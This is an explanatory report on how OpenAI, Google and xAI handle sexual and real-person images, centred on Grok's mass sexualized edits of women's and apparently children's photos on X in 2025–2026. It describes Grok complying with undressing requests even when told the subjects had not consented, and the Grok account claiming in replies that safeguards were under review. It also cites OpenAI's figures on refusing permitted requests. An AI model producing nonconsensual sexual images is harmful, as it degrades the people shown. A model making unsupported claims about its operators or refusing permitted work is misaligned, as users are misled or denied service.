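OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content for adults. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, forbids sexual violence, "non-consensual intimate content" and the sexualization of anyone under 18. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect two months before the wave of Grok images, already banned nonconsensual content.

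OpenAI is stricter about pictures. In March 2025 it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator's risks and safety tests, and in it the company committed to preventing "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery". OpenAI also blocked sexual material in Sora. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that the company checked the request, several frames of the finished video and a transcript of the audio.

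These rules do not settle whether a bikini picture is allowed, since it is not necessarily erotic. The women in the Grok scandal were real and had not consented to the images, so the rules about real people are more relevant.

### Rules on real people and their photos

OpenAI loosened its rules on images of real people before the scandal. It had tried to block every picture of a public figure in its earlier DALL-E models. From March 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, arguing that such images can be useful for satire, education and political speech. It kept the ban on erotic content and promised "heightened safeguards" against sexual deepfakes.

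OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), updated that July, told users not to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The rule is so broad that, taken literally, it forbids adding a party hat to a colleague's photo without consent. ChatGPT cannot check whether the colleague agreed, so in practice OpenAI has to block edits that look harmful and trust users about the rest.

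OpenAI protected children more strictly. When it launched its image generator, it blocked all edits to photos that appeared to show a real child. It identified these photos with a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97 percent of the photorealistic children. About a fifth of the pictures it put in that category did not belong there, and OpenAI said the classifier might mistake young-looking adults for children. The company had deliberately tuned it to err in that direction, which means some adults could not edit their own photos. xAI, by contrast, had treated needless refusals as a fault to fix, at least in Grok's text answers.

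Sora began with tighter limits than ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched the Sora 2 model in fall 2025, it restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. By March 2026, users could animate photos of family and friends after stating that they had consent. Users could easily lie about this, but OpenAI also applied stricter filters to these videos than to others. It tried to block public figures unless they had lent their likeness through a special feature. The company closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

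In *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, Google encourages adults to edit photos, for example to try out hairstyles, but it withholds editing from users under 18. Google does not require consent for every edit, but it bans nonconsensual intimate images. Its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" among the privacy violations Google looks for. Repeat offenders can lose access to its AI products.

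If someone uses Gemini to alter a person's likeness, that person can also complain to Google. Google asks for a copy of the image and a selfie to prove identity, and may then restrict the account of whoever made the image. The process cannot remove the image from the internet.

As written, xAI's 2025 policy prohibited a narrower range of images than OpenAI's or Google's. A user could argue that a bikini picture was allowed under xAI's policy because it wasn't pornographic, but that defense wouldn't work under OpenAI's rule, which required consent for the edit itself.

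### OpenAI's plan for erotica

In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and that this made it less enjoyable for people without mental health problems. He presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). One could make much the same argument for Ani.

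But Altman was offering less than xAI already did. The news site Parameter reported that adults who passed an age check would have been allowed sexual conversations in text, while OpenAI kept its restrictions on explicit images, audio and video.

OpenAI missed the December date and postponed the feature again in March 2026. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* said that OpenAI still believed in the principle, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, attributes the decision to objections from those three groups. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it wanted to focus on other products, which could also be true. In September 2026, the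 Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained.

The plan separates two decisions that people often discuss together. The first is whether adults may have sexual content at all, for which the main safeguard is a reliable age check. The second is whether users may make sexual images of real people. Checking the user's age does not protect the woman in the photo, because the man undressing her may well be an adult.

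OpenAI planned to allow sexual text for adults but continue to forbid sexual deepfakes. Musk described a similar boundary in January 2026, saying Grok would allow American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as Siddiqui and colleagues reported.

OpenAI never released the feature, so its plan doesn't prove that the separation works in practice. The company also left out images and so avoided the hardest part, which is telling invented adults from real ones.

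### Bikini pictures made with Gemini and ChatGPT

Just before Christmas 2025, around the time X added the edit image button, WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that people were misusing both companies' chatbots. In a Reddit discussion, users exchanged advice on getting Gemini to make revealing pictures. Many of the images showed invented women, but one user posted a photo of a clothed woman and another replied with an altered version. Reddit removed the material after WIRED asked about it. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025), a report in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, noted that users often made and shared such images without the women's consent.

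Google told WIRED it had clear policies against using its tools for sexually explicit content. That answer doesn't fully address the issue, since a bikini picture may not be explicit. OpenAI said it had relaxed some of ChatGPT's limits on adult bodies in nonsexual situations during 2025. It added that users may not alter another person's likeness without consent, and that it can ban accounts for making explicit deepfakes.

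OpenAI's reply suggests that the problem arose from permitting swimwear, which requires the software to determine whether the woman in a photo is real and whether the edit undresses her. WIRED's examples show that both companies' safeguards could fail at this, but not how often they did. Posts on a forum where people share their successes are poor evidence of the failure rate.

Undressing tools also exist beyond the big chatbots. WIRED later found pages promoting such services on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face bans sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent, and some of the pages disappeared after WIRED contacted the company.

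### The Reuters test of four chatbots

The most direct comparison comes from tests by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, whose results appear in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subjects had not consented. They ran the tests on January 14–16 and January 27–28, 2026, after X had announced restrictions on Grok.

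| Requests to Grok | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 55 on January 14–16 | 45 | 82 percent |
| 43 on January 27–28 | 29 | 67 percent |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok called the request inappropriate only seven times. In the other unsuccessful attempts, it did not respond, showed a generic error or made pictures of different people. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round was due to a change by xAI or to chance.

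The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same requests. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. Meta said its tools would not comply with such requests, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was monitoring use closely. xAI repeatedly sent its standard message, "Legacy Media Lies", and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply.

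The gap is far too large to be explained by chance differences in wording. But The Independent does not report how many requests each rival received, and the Reuters reporters made their requests easy to refuse by stating that the person had not agreed. Someone who wants a bikini picture of a classmate would not normally mention that. The Reddit users probably didn't, which may be why they got pictures from chatbots that refused Reuters. Google and OpenAI could also have tightened their checks after WIRED's article.

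Grok's results are more damaging for the same reason. It made the images even though the lack of consent was clear in these cases.

OpenAI's own tests from March 2025 give some idea of how well it blocks sexual images in general. They used 364 examples from outside testers' attempts to get erotic content. With all safeguards on, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.9 percent of the relevant cases, but it also refused 11.6 percent of the requests that OpenAI's rules allowed. With only the separate checks on requests and images, and no refusals by the chatbot itself, the figures were 97.1 and 8.8 percent, so OpenAI accepted more wrong refusals in exchange for a small gain in safety.

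By 2026, OpenAI was also analyzing the uploaded photo and the user's instruction together to spot malicious edits of the kind Grok had made. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that between 0.5 and 1 percent of sexual requests designed to defeat the safeguards produced a forbidden image that reached the user. The previous version let through 2.1 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.6.

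OpenAI reported these percentages about its own product and used different requests from the Reuters reporters, so comparing the 1 percent with Grok's 82 percent would be misleading. The percentages do show that a company can block the great majority of sexual requests and still miss some, which fits WIRED's findings.

### Whether Grok was unlike other services

David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok "is just completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works". He was talking about xAI's decision to build its editing tools into X, which let sexual images spread faster than ever before. Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) also said that Grok has a built-in distribution system that other AI chatbots lack.

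In January 2026, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, acknowledging similar problems on other AI platforms but arguing that Grok "merits special attention", according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Their reasons were that xAI had made the images easy to produce, had developed models to include explicit content such as spicy mode, and had connected Grok to a social network with a huge number of users. They did not accuse the company of designing Grok for malicious purposes.

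The attorneys general have the better account. Thiel is right about publication, but Gemini and ChatGPT also edit photos of strangers, and people abused them in the same way. Publication can't be the whole difference either, because Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualized images on request after xAI had blocked them in public posts on X, while three rivals refused. This difference in enforcement is the best supported of all.

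Differences in the written rules probably mattered less, since xAI's own ban on pornographic likenesses had not stopped Grok Imagine from producing topless videos of Taylor Swift. But xAI was the only one of the three companies to sell sexual video as a feature.

Other companies may not stay stricter than xAI. David Evan Harris, the Berkeley lecturer, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but were now relaxing that restriction. OpenAI's changes in 2025 support his claim. Kelley Drye, however, expects state attorneys general to demand the same protections from other AI platforms as from xAI.

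## Altering real people's photos on X, May 2025 to January 2026

Grok was already undressing people in photos in May 2025, three months before xAI released spicy mode. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo on X, tag the Grok account and ask it to take off her clothes. Grok would post a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie in the same thread. By the first week of January 2026, the account was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day, and by most counts more than half were sexualized.

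### The requests of May 2025 and xAI's answer

xAI and X had put the necessary pieces together in March 2025. That month xAI added photo editing to Grok, and X began letting people call on the chatbot by tagging it in a reply, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The undressing requests seem to have caught on first in Kenya, where the news site Citizen Digital called them a trend among Kenyans on X. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed them and alerted 404 Media.

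*Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported on May 6 that Grok usually posted the altered picture directly under the original. Sometimes it replied with a link to a separate Grok chat that would generate the image. It refused to make anyone fully nude. In one thread it declined because showing nudity "can violate privacy and consent", although it had just altered the same woman's photo so that she seemed to be in her underwear. Reporters had found the same limit on nudity in August 2024, but it now applied to photos of people who were not famous.

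Maiberg had written for years about "nudify" apps, most of which go further than Grok did by producing full nudes of anyone. He still thought Grok was particularly bad because it was so easy to access and often posted the result where the woman and her followers would see it.

X did not immediately respond to 404 Media's questions. When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, asked the Grok account to explain itself, it replied that the incident "highlights a gap in our safeguards" and that "we" were reviewing policies on consent (Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*). Because the chatbot generated this reply, it is not evidence that anyone at the company had planned a review.

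xAI did change the product, though. On photos posted after May 7, Grok answered similar requests with "I can't help with that", Digital Camera World found. The magazine also recalled that Grok had once made pictures of Kamala Harris in a bikini and had reportedly stopped, and it asked why the same restriction had not covered everyone else. xAI evidently could block these requests within a day or so of bad publicity. At that time Newcombe was describing dozens of users, so the problem was still small.

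### The edit image button and the last days of December

The refusals later stopped, and xAI has never said when or why. It may have blocked only certain wordings, which users learned to avoid. A newer image model may have lacked the block, or someone may have loosened it on purpose. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies online platforms, reports that undressing requests to the Grok account escalated throughout December. Fortune (2026) wrote that they grew rapidly late in the month, when Grok "apparently began granting a large number" of requests to modify other people's images.

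X added the edit image button in the same period. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, dates the "deluge of complaints" to its release. The button made it obvious to every X user that they could now edit photos on the platform, including other people's. But users did not need it to undress anyone, because tagging the Grok account had already worked in May. In *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, a Digital Camera World writer says she briefly mistook the new headlines for an old post.

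The researchers counted images that the Grok account posted, so their counts probably leave out pictures that people made with the button and then saved or shared from their own profiles.

On December 28, the Grok account posted what AI Forensics calls an "apology", in quotation marks, for sexualized images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old. X also turned off the account's media tab, the page that collects its pictures. Gamereactor's *Elon Musk's Grok AI removes media tab* noted that Grok kept fulfilling the requests. Hiding the tab made it harder for outsiders to see how many images there were, but the women's altered photos remained in the threads.

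Musk then joined in, asking Grok to put him in a bikini. It produced a picture of his face on a body in dark swimwear, and he replied "Perfect", according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026). On December 31 he shared a bikini picture of himself and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Interest "exploded" that day, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many.

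The surge had probably begun before Musk's posts, although those numbers make it look as if he started it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, started its own count on December 29 and found about 4.62 million images. If it counted the same way as the Times, Grok posted between 120,000 and 220,000 images on December 29 and 30 together. That is an average of at least 60,000 a day, compared with at most 27,000 a day in the week before. Use was therefore rising quickly before New Year's Eve, and Musk's jokes came early in the surge. They showed a very large audience what the tool could do and that the owner of X found it funny.

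### Julie Yukari and the first week of January

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. She told reporters she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine" (Reuters, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

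Yukari's protest made things worse by drawing attention to both her photo and the method. Other women also had to choose between staying silent and drawing more attention. Conger and colleagues report that on January 5, one woman told Grok to delete a sexualized picture of her, writing "I didn't give you my permission".

Some requests had more to do with humiliation than desire. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an American immigration agent killed in Minneapolis on January 7, and added a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Because both pictures showed people in bikinis, a rule against nudity would not have stopped either one.

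Governments reacted faster than the company. By January 2, French ministers had reported X to prosecutors and regulators, calling the content "manifestly illegal". India's IT ministry told X in a letter that the platform had failed to prevent the misuse and gave it 72 hours to report the steps it was taking. On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

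On January 2, Musk posted laugh-cry emojis under bikini edits of famous people. He replied with the same emoji to a user who said their feed looked like a bar packed with women in bikinis. Meanwhile, the Grok account told users that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. TechSpot reported that an X spokesperson repeated the warning and said X removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts.

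The warning put the responsibility on users and covered only illegal images, not the many bikini pictures that may have been lawful. On January 6, Fortune reported that users could still get pictures of women in transparent swimwear. The same day, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. On January 8 or 9, the company limited the Grok account's image generation on X to paying users.

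### How an edit on X differed from a spicy video

In August 2025, spicy mode users generally started with a picture that Grok had generated. On X, requesters started with a photograph that a real person had posted of herself, and they did not have to save or upload it. As a result, the targets changed from celebrities to almost anyone. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) identified public figures in only 6 percent of the Grok account's images and concluded that most of the other people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

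Spicy mode needed only a tap, whereas on X users had to post a short public request saying what they wanted. This should have made the abuse easier to stop, and xAI's refusals in May show that it knew how to block such requests. AI Forensics stresses that simple, direct requests worked, without users having to circumvent anything.

A spicy video went privately to the person who made it, while the Grok account replied publicly under the victim's post. In the AI Forensics sample of 50,000 posts that mention Grok, 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replied to somebody else's post. The sample includes factual questions to Grok, so these are not percentages of abusive requests, but they do show that users normally called Grok into other people's threads.

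Both features were free for most of this period, but spicy mode required users to turn on adult content and state their age, while Grok on X required neither. AI Forensics found that accounts with verification, which X sells as part of its subscriptions, requested 22 percent of the Grok account's images before X limited the feature to paying users and virtually all of them afterward. The limit would therefore have stopped most of these requests if it had existed in December.

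Perhaps the most important difference is that users on X could copy one another. Each request was visible together with its result, so other users could see what Grok would make and how to ask for it. Someone who makes a spicy video at home doesn't teach anyone else how to do it unless they post it with an explanation. Bouchaud describes teenagers, mostly girls, who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as turning them into a ballerina. Other users, apparently men, then asked for sexual or degrading versions in the comments, and Grok complied. Several of these requests were under one girl's post.

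Until then, programs that undress people in photos had stayed out of the mainstream because they were hard to access. Reuters notes that they had existed for years on niche websites and Telegram channels, where using them usually took some effort or money.

### The counts of sexualized images

At least five researchers and organizations tried to measure the surge in altered photos. Reuters reviewed public requests to Grok, and Bouchaud analyzed a collection of its images. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, counted images by the hour for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated totals. The results range from 21 images to three million, mainly because they measured different things.

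| Who counted | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes at midday Eastern Time, January 2 | Public requests to Grok | Requests to show a person in a photo wearing a bikini | 102 requests; Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly with 7 |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images from the Grok account | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53 percent |
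| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Images from the Grok account | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, out of 4.4 million in the whole period | Sexualized images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images | Sexualized images of anyone | 65 percent, or 3 million |

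Grok complied in at least 28 of the 102 cases Reuters tallied, or a little over a quarter. The tally is useful for that rate but is a poor measure of scale. Grok posted an average of about 340 images a minute in the nine days the Times studied, or about 3,400 every ten minutes, so the reporters must have seen only part of the traffic unless January 2 was very quiet. Most of the requests they tallied had also disappeared within 90 minutes of being posted, so anyone who counted later would have missed them.

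Bouchaud's sample came mostly from the days before the peak. A Google AI model classified each picture by clothing, apparent age and gender, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Of the pictures showing people in minimal attire, 81 percent showed women. About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images, or fewer than three each on average, so the behavior was fairly widespread. Bouchaud also tried to estimate the users' gender. Only 30 percent of the profiles had a picture with a face, and the software classified 83 percent of those as male. A separate check of first names gave almost the same result.

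Oh's hourly rate is probably too low. TechSpot reports that she found 85 percent of Grok's images to be sexualized, which implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. The Times's total averages more than 20,000 an hour. January 5 and 6 were unlikely to be slow days, given the record traffic Bier announced, so Oh's collection must have missed many images. Her 85 percent may also be too high if the images she collected were not typical of Grok's output.

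Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. They called their estimate conservative. The Center found 1.2 million more over a period only two days longer, but the two estimates are compatible because the Center included men and children and used a broad definition.

The Times compares Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. Grok's output was far bigger, but many of its pictures showed swimwear while the forum's videos were explicit, so the numbers are a better comparison of reach than of severity.

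### Working through the estimate of three million

Sources disagree on the dates of the Center's study. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) and the Times give December 29 to January 8. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* give January 9 as the end date. Nearly all sources agree that the period lasted 11 days, and 11 full days from December 29 end on January 8. Engadget's rate of 190 sexualized images a minute is also correct only for an 11-day period. The confusion probably arose because the payment limit took effect on January 9.

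The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which lists 12,995 sexualized images in the sample of 20,000, or 65 percent. The account had posted about 4.62 million images in all, so each sampled image represents about 231. Multiplying 12,995 by 231 gives an estimate of roughly 3,002,000 sexualized images.

For a random sample of *n* = 20,000 and a proportion of *p* = 0.65, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.34 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is therefore about 0.7 points either way. This gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million for the total.

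That range accounts only for sampling error. It holds only if the sample was random, the total of 4.62 million is right and every image was correctly categorized. An AI tool sorted the images, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives the tool's F1 score as 95 percent, a measure that falls with both false alarms and misses. If all of the tool's errors were false alarms, the real number would be about 2.7 million, and if all were misses, about 3.3 million. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the true figure probably lies well inside those extremes, but misclassification could still shift the estimate ten times as far as sampling error.

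The Center counted as "sexualized" photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and any picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at the requests. A woman Grok invented from a text prompt counts the same as Julie Yukari or Musk in a bikini. The count would also include someone's own beach photo in swimwear, even if they had only asked Grok to brighten the sky.

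The OECD's incident database is therefore wrong to describe the total as three million *nonconsensual* images. Nobody has measured how many of them altered a real person's photo against that person's wishes. The share must be large, since people mostly called on Grok under other users' posts, and their image requests very often contained words such as "her" and "bikini". Even if only a third of the Center's total were nonconsensual, that would be a million images in 11 days.

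### Images that appeared to show children

The Center found 101 sexualized images in its sample that probably showed children. Scaling up that count in the same way gives an estimate of 23,338, or one every 41 seconds. This estimate is much less precise because it is based on so few images. Chance alone could shift a count of 101 by about 20 in either direction, so the 95 percent range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

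According to Red Hot Cyber, staff checked these images by hand, which removes the software's most obvious mistakes. They still had to guess ages from appearance, and Grok may make a person look younger or older when it redraws her. If the checkers had mistaken one in 500 of the nearly 13,000 sexualized adults for a child, that would account for about a quarter of the 101. They may also have taken some teenagers for adults. The Center's figure also leaves out cartoons, and it estimated that another 9,900 of those sexualized children.

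Bouchaud's data suggest a lower rate. About 2 percent of the AI Forensics images showed a person who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes children in ordinary clothes and legal adults. When Bouchaud examined these images manually, 30 showed young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, including some transparent clothing. That rate, 30 in 20,000, is less than a third of the Center's and would amount to about 7,000 images over the period the Center studied. The samples come from different dates, and AI Forensics looked only at clothing, while the Center also counted sexual poses. Both results still imply thousands of images of children.

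These images may not all legally be child sexual abuse material, but some of the cases are disturbing either way. One user had Grok turn a child's selfie, taken before school, into a picture of her in a bikini, and the post was still on X on January 15. Engadget reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the sample were also still on X that day. Even when X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

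### What people made on Grok's own site and app

None of the five counts covers Grok Imagine's website and app, where users create content in private. There is much less evidence from there, but the images are much more explicit. On January 7, WIRED published findings from about 800 pieces of content that AI Forensics had recovered from Grok Imagine. The content included photorealistic nudity and sexual acts, some involving female celebrities. Almost 10 percent of the items appeared to show very young people in sexual activity.

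That share is about 20 times the Center's rate for children on X, but the two are not comparable. The 800 items were those researchers managed to recover, not a random sample of everything users made. Content that people share or leave accessible may be more extreme than the rest, or less extreme, because people who make illegal images have good reason to hide them. The 10 percent figure therefore cannot be applied to Grok Imagine's total output.

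AI Forensics later analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of what it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found political deepfakes and images of people who might be minors, and it reported the images of suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French hotline for illegal content. It was still finding such material in the third week of January. By then, the share of the Grok account's pictures on X that showed people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10 percent. The difference suggests that xAI had tightened the checks on X and left those in the app looser.

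The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has the most serious evidence. Users of a dark web forum boasted of using Grok Imagine to make sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13. The foundation's analysts found images that appeared to come from the tool and judged them criminal under British law (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026)). The link to Grok rests partly on the offenders' own accounts of their methods, though the charity's staff found it credible. In August 2025, The Verge's reporter had seen Grok keep children out of spicy videos. That safeguard either failed later or did not apply to the way these users worked.

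### How much of the harm came from spicy mode

Almost none of the altered photos posted publicly on X depended directly on spicy mode. The five counts cover still images, or requests for them, that users made by tagging the Grok account, while spicy mode animates a picture in Grok Imagine. Users were undressing women in photos on X before the setting existed, and if xAI had deleted it in November, the Grok account could still have made the same bikini pictures in January. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two attorneys general now allege that xAI built spicy mode to produce nudity. Most of the pictures on X, however, stopped short of nudity.

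The timing also suggests that something other than spicy mode caused the increase. Spicy mode had been available for almost five months when the numbers rose, and in late December the Grok account was still posting only about 35,000 images a day. What changed around then was the edit image button, Grok's readiness to grant such requests, and Musk's posts.

Grok Imagine's spicy setting may have contributed to the edits of real people's photos, but such edits didn't require it. Grok produced them in May 2025, and ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes did too without any spicy setting. Still, the setting and the edits could both be considered parts of Grok Imagine. Virginia's complaint describes the editing tools on X as Grok's own, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), and X's safety team referred to people misusing Grok Imagine when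 it responded to the lawsuits. A model that xAI had trained to make sexual videos may well have been more willing to undress someone in a photo, and former employees' accounts of sexual material in Grok's training make this plausible.

The published findings do not show what share of the 800 recovered private items, if any, came from spicy mode rather than typed requests. This gap matters because a video of a sexual act or a topless picture of a 12-year-old can do far more damage than a bikini edit, so a small number of files from the app could account for much of the harm, even compared with millions on X. The University of Oxford's expert comment attributes the celebrity videos and the edited photos to the same decision to build Grok with fewer safeguards than other assistants. That may be right about the company's attitude, but xAI could have closed either route and left the other open.

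## What xAI restricted after January 2026 and what it kept

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation by the Grok account on X to paid subscribers. Five days later, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing. By March 19, people also had to pay to use Grok Imagine in xAI's own app and on its website. But xAI continued to allow sexual content. On the day of X's announcement, Musk wrote that Grok should still show some nudity, but only of imaginary adults.

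### The order of the restrictions

Grok makes images in several places, and none of the changes covered all of them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Subscription needed to make images | Grok account on X | The edit image button, the Grok app and the website |
| January 14 | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Grok account on X, in every country | The Grok app and website |
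| January 14 | No generated images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing | X, only where such images are illegal | Places without such a law, and the separate app |
| By March 19 | Subscription needed for Grok Imagine | Grok app and website | Whatever subscribers could already make |

The first restriction was easy to avoid, since the edit image button and the Grok app remained free.

On January 14, X's safety team went further and said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to the German broadcaster DW. X did not mention the edit image button in that sentence. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the ban included paying subscribers.

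Press accounts disagree about how far the ban reached. The Associated Press article *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that Grok would refuse these edits in places where they are illegal, which makes the whole ban sound regional. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the Grok account would stop altering photos of real people in this way worldwide, while X would stop users from generating new images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images are illegal. DeepLearning.AI's account fits X's wording better.

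Regional blocking, or geoblocking, normally depends on where the user is, so a user in a country that allows such pictures can make one of a woman whose own country bans them. Geoblocking also requires the company to decide what each country's law prohibits, and these laws often don't cover bikini pictures, as the narrow American definition of an intimate image shows.

Governments had pressured the company all week. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia a day later, and California opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the block on January 21, after xAI promised to remove certain tools to protect children. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X said it had added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on February 1. Social Media Today reports that Musk first defended users' right to generate whatever the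 law allowed, and that xAI changed the software under the threat of regional bans. The timing supports this, since Musk had been laughing at bikini edits less than two weeks before X's announcement.

### Why payment does not limit what the model makes

A subscription requirement limits who can make a request, but Popular AI points out that the image generator still has to accept or refuse each edit.

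According to AI Forensics, paying accounts requested 22 percent of the Grok account's images before the change, and about half of all the account's images showed people in minimal attire. If only subscribers can make requests, and they want the same things as everyone else, every 1,000 images would fall to 220, and the number showing people in minimal attire would fall from about 500 to about 110. That is a large reduction, but it gives no added protection to women whose photos subscribers choose.

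By the third week of January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10 percent. At that rate, fewer than 22 of the 220 would show them. The payment requirement alone can't explain the drop unless subscribers were much less interested in such images than other users, so the ban on edits probably caused most of it. Bad publicity may also have discouraged some people from asking for them.

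The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January wanted it to prevent the images and did not consider a paywall enough, according to Kelley Drye. Virginia's attorney general now alleges that the subscription requirement failed to stop the images and let the company profit from them, as Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports. Payment records could help identify offenders, but only after they have made an image.

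### Musk's R-rated rule

Musk wrote in a post on January 14 that, with the adult setting on, Grok is "supposed" to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", consistent with R-rated movies on Apple TV. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said the rule would vary elsewhere according to local law.

In the United States, anyone under 17 needs a parent or adult guardian to see an R-rated film in a theater. The comparison has some appeal because most American adults know roughly what such films contain, and few of them are scandalized by a topless actress on Apple TV. But R-rated films can also include sex scenes and full nudity, so "upper body nudity" is a narrower limit, and presumably the one Musk meant.

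Films also have two protections that Grok lacks. Actors who appear nude have agreed to it, and raters watch the finished film before giving it an R. Grok delivers images by the million, so only software can check them before users see them.

Musk's R-rated rule covers nudity, but not most of what happened to women on X. It doesn't address a picture of a real woman in a bikini, because she isn't nude. The separate ban on edits covers that picture on the Grok account, but in the app, a user could follow Musk's rule and still edit a photo of a colleague to show her in her underwear.

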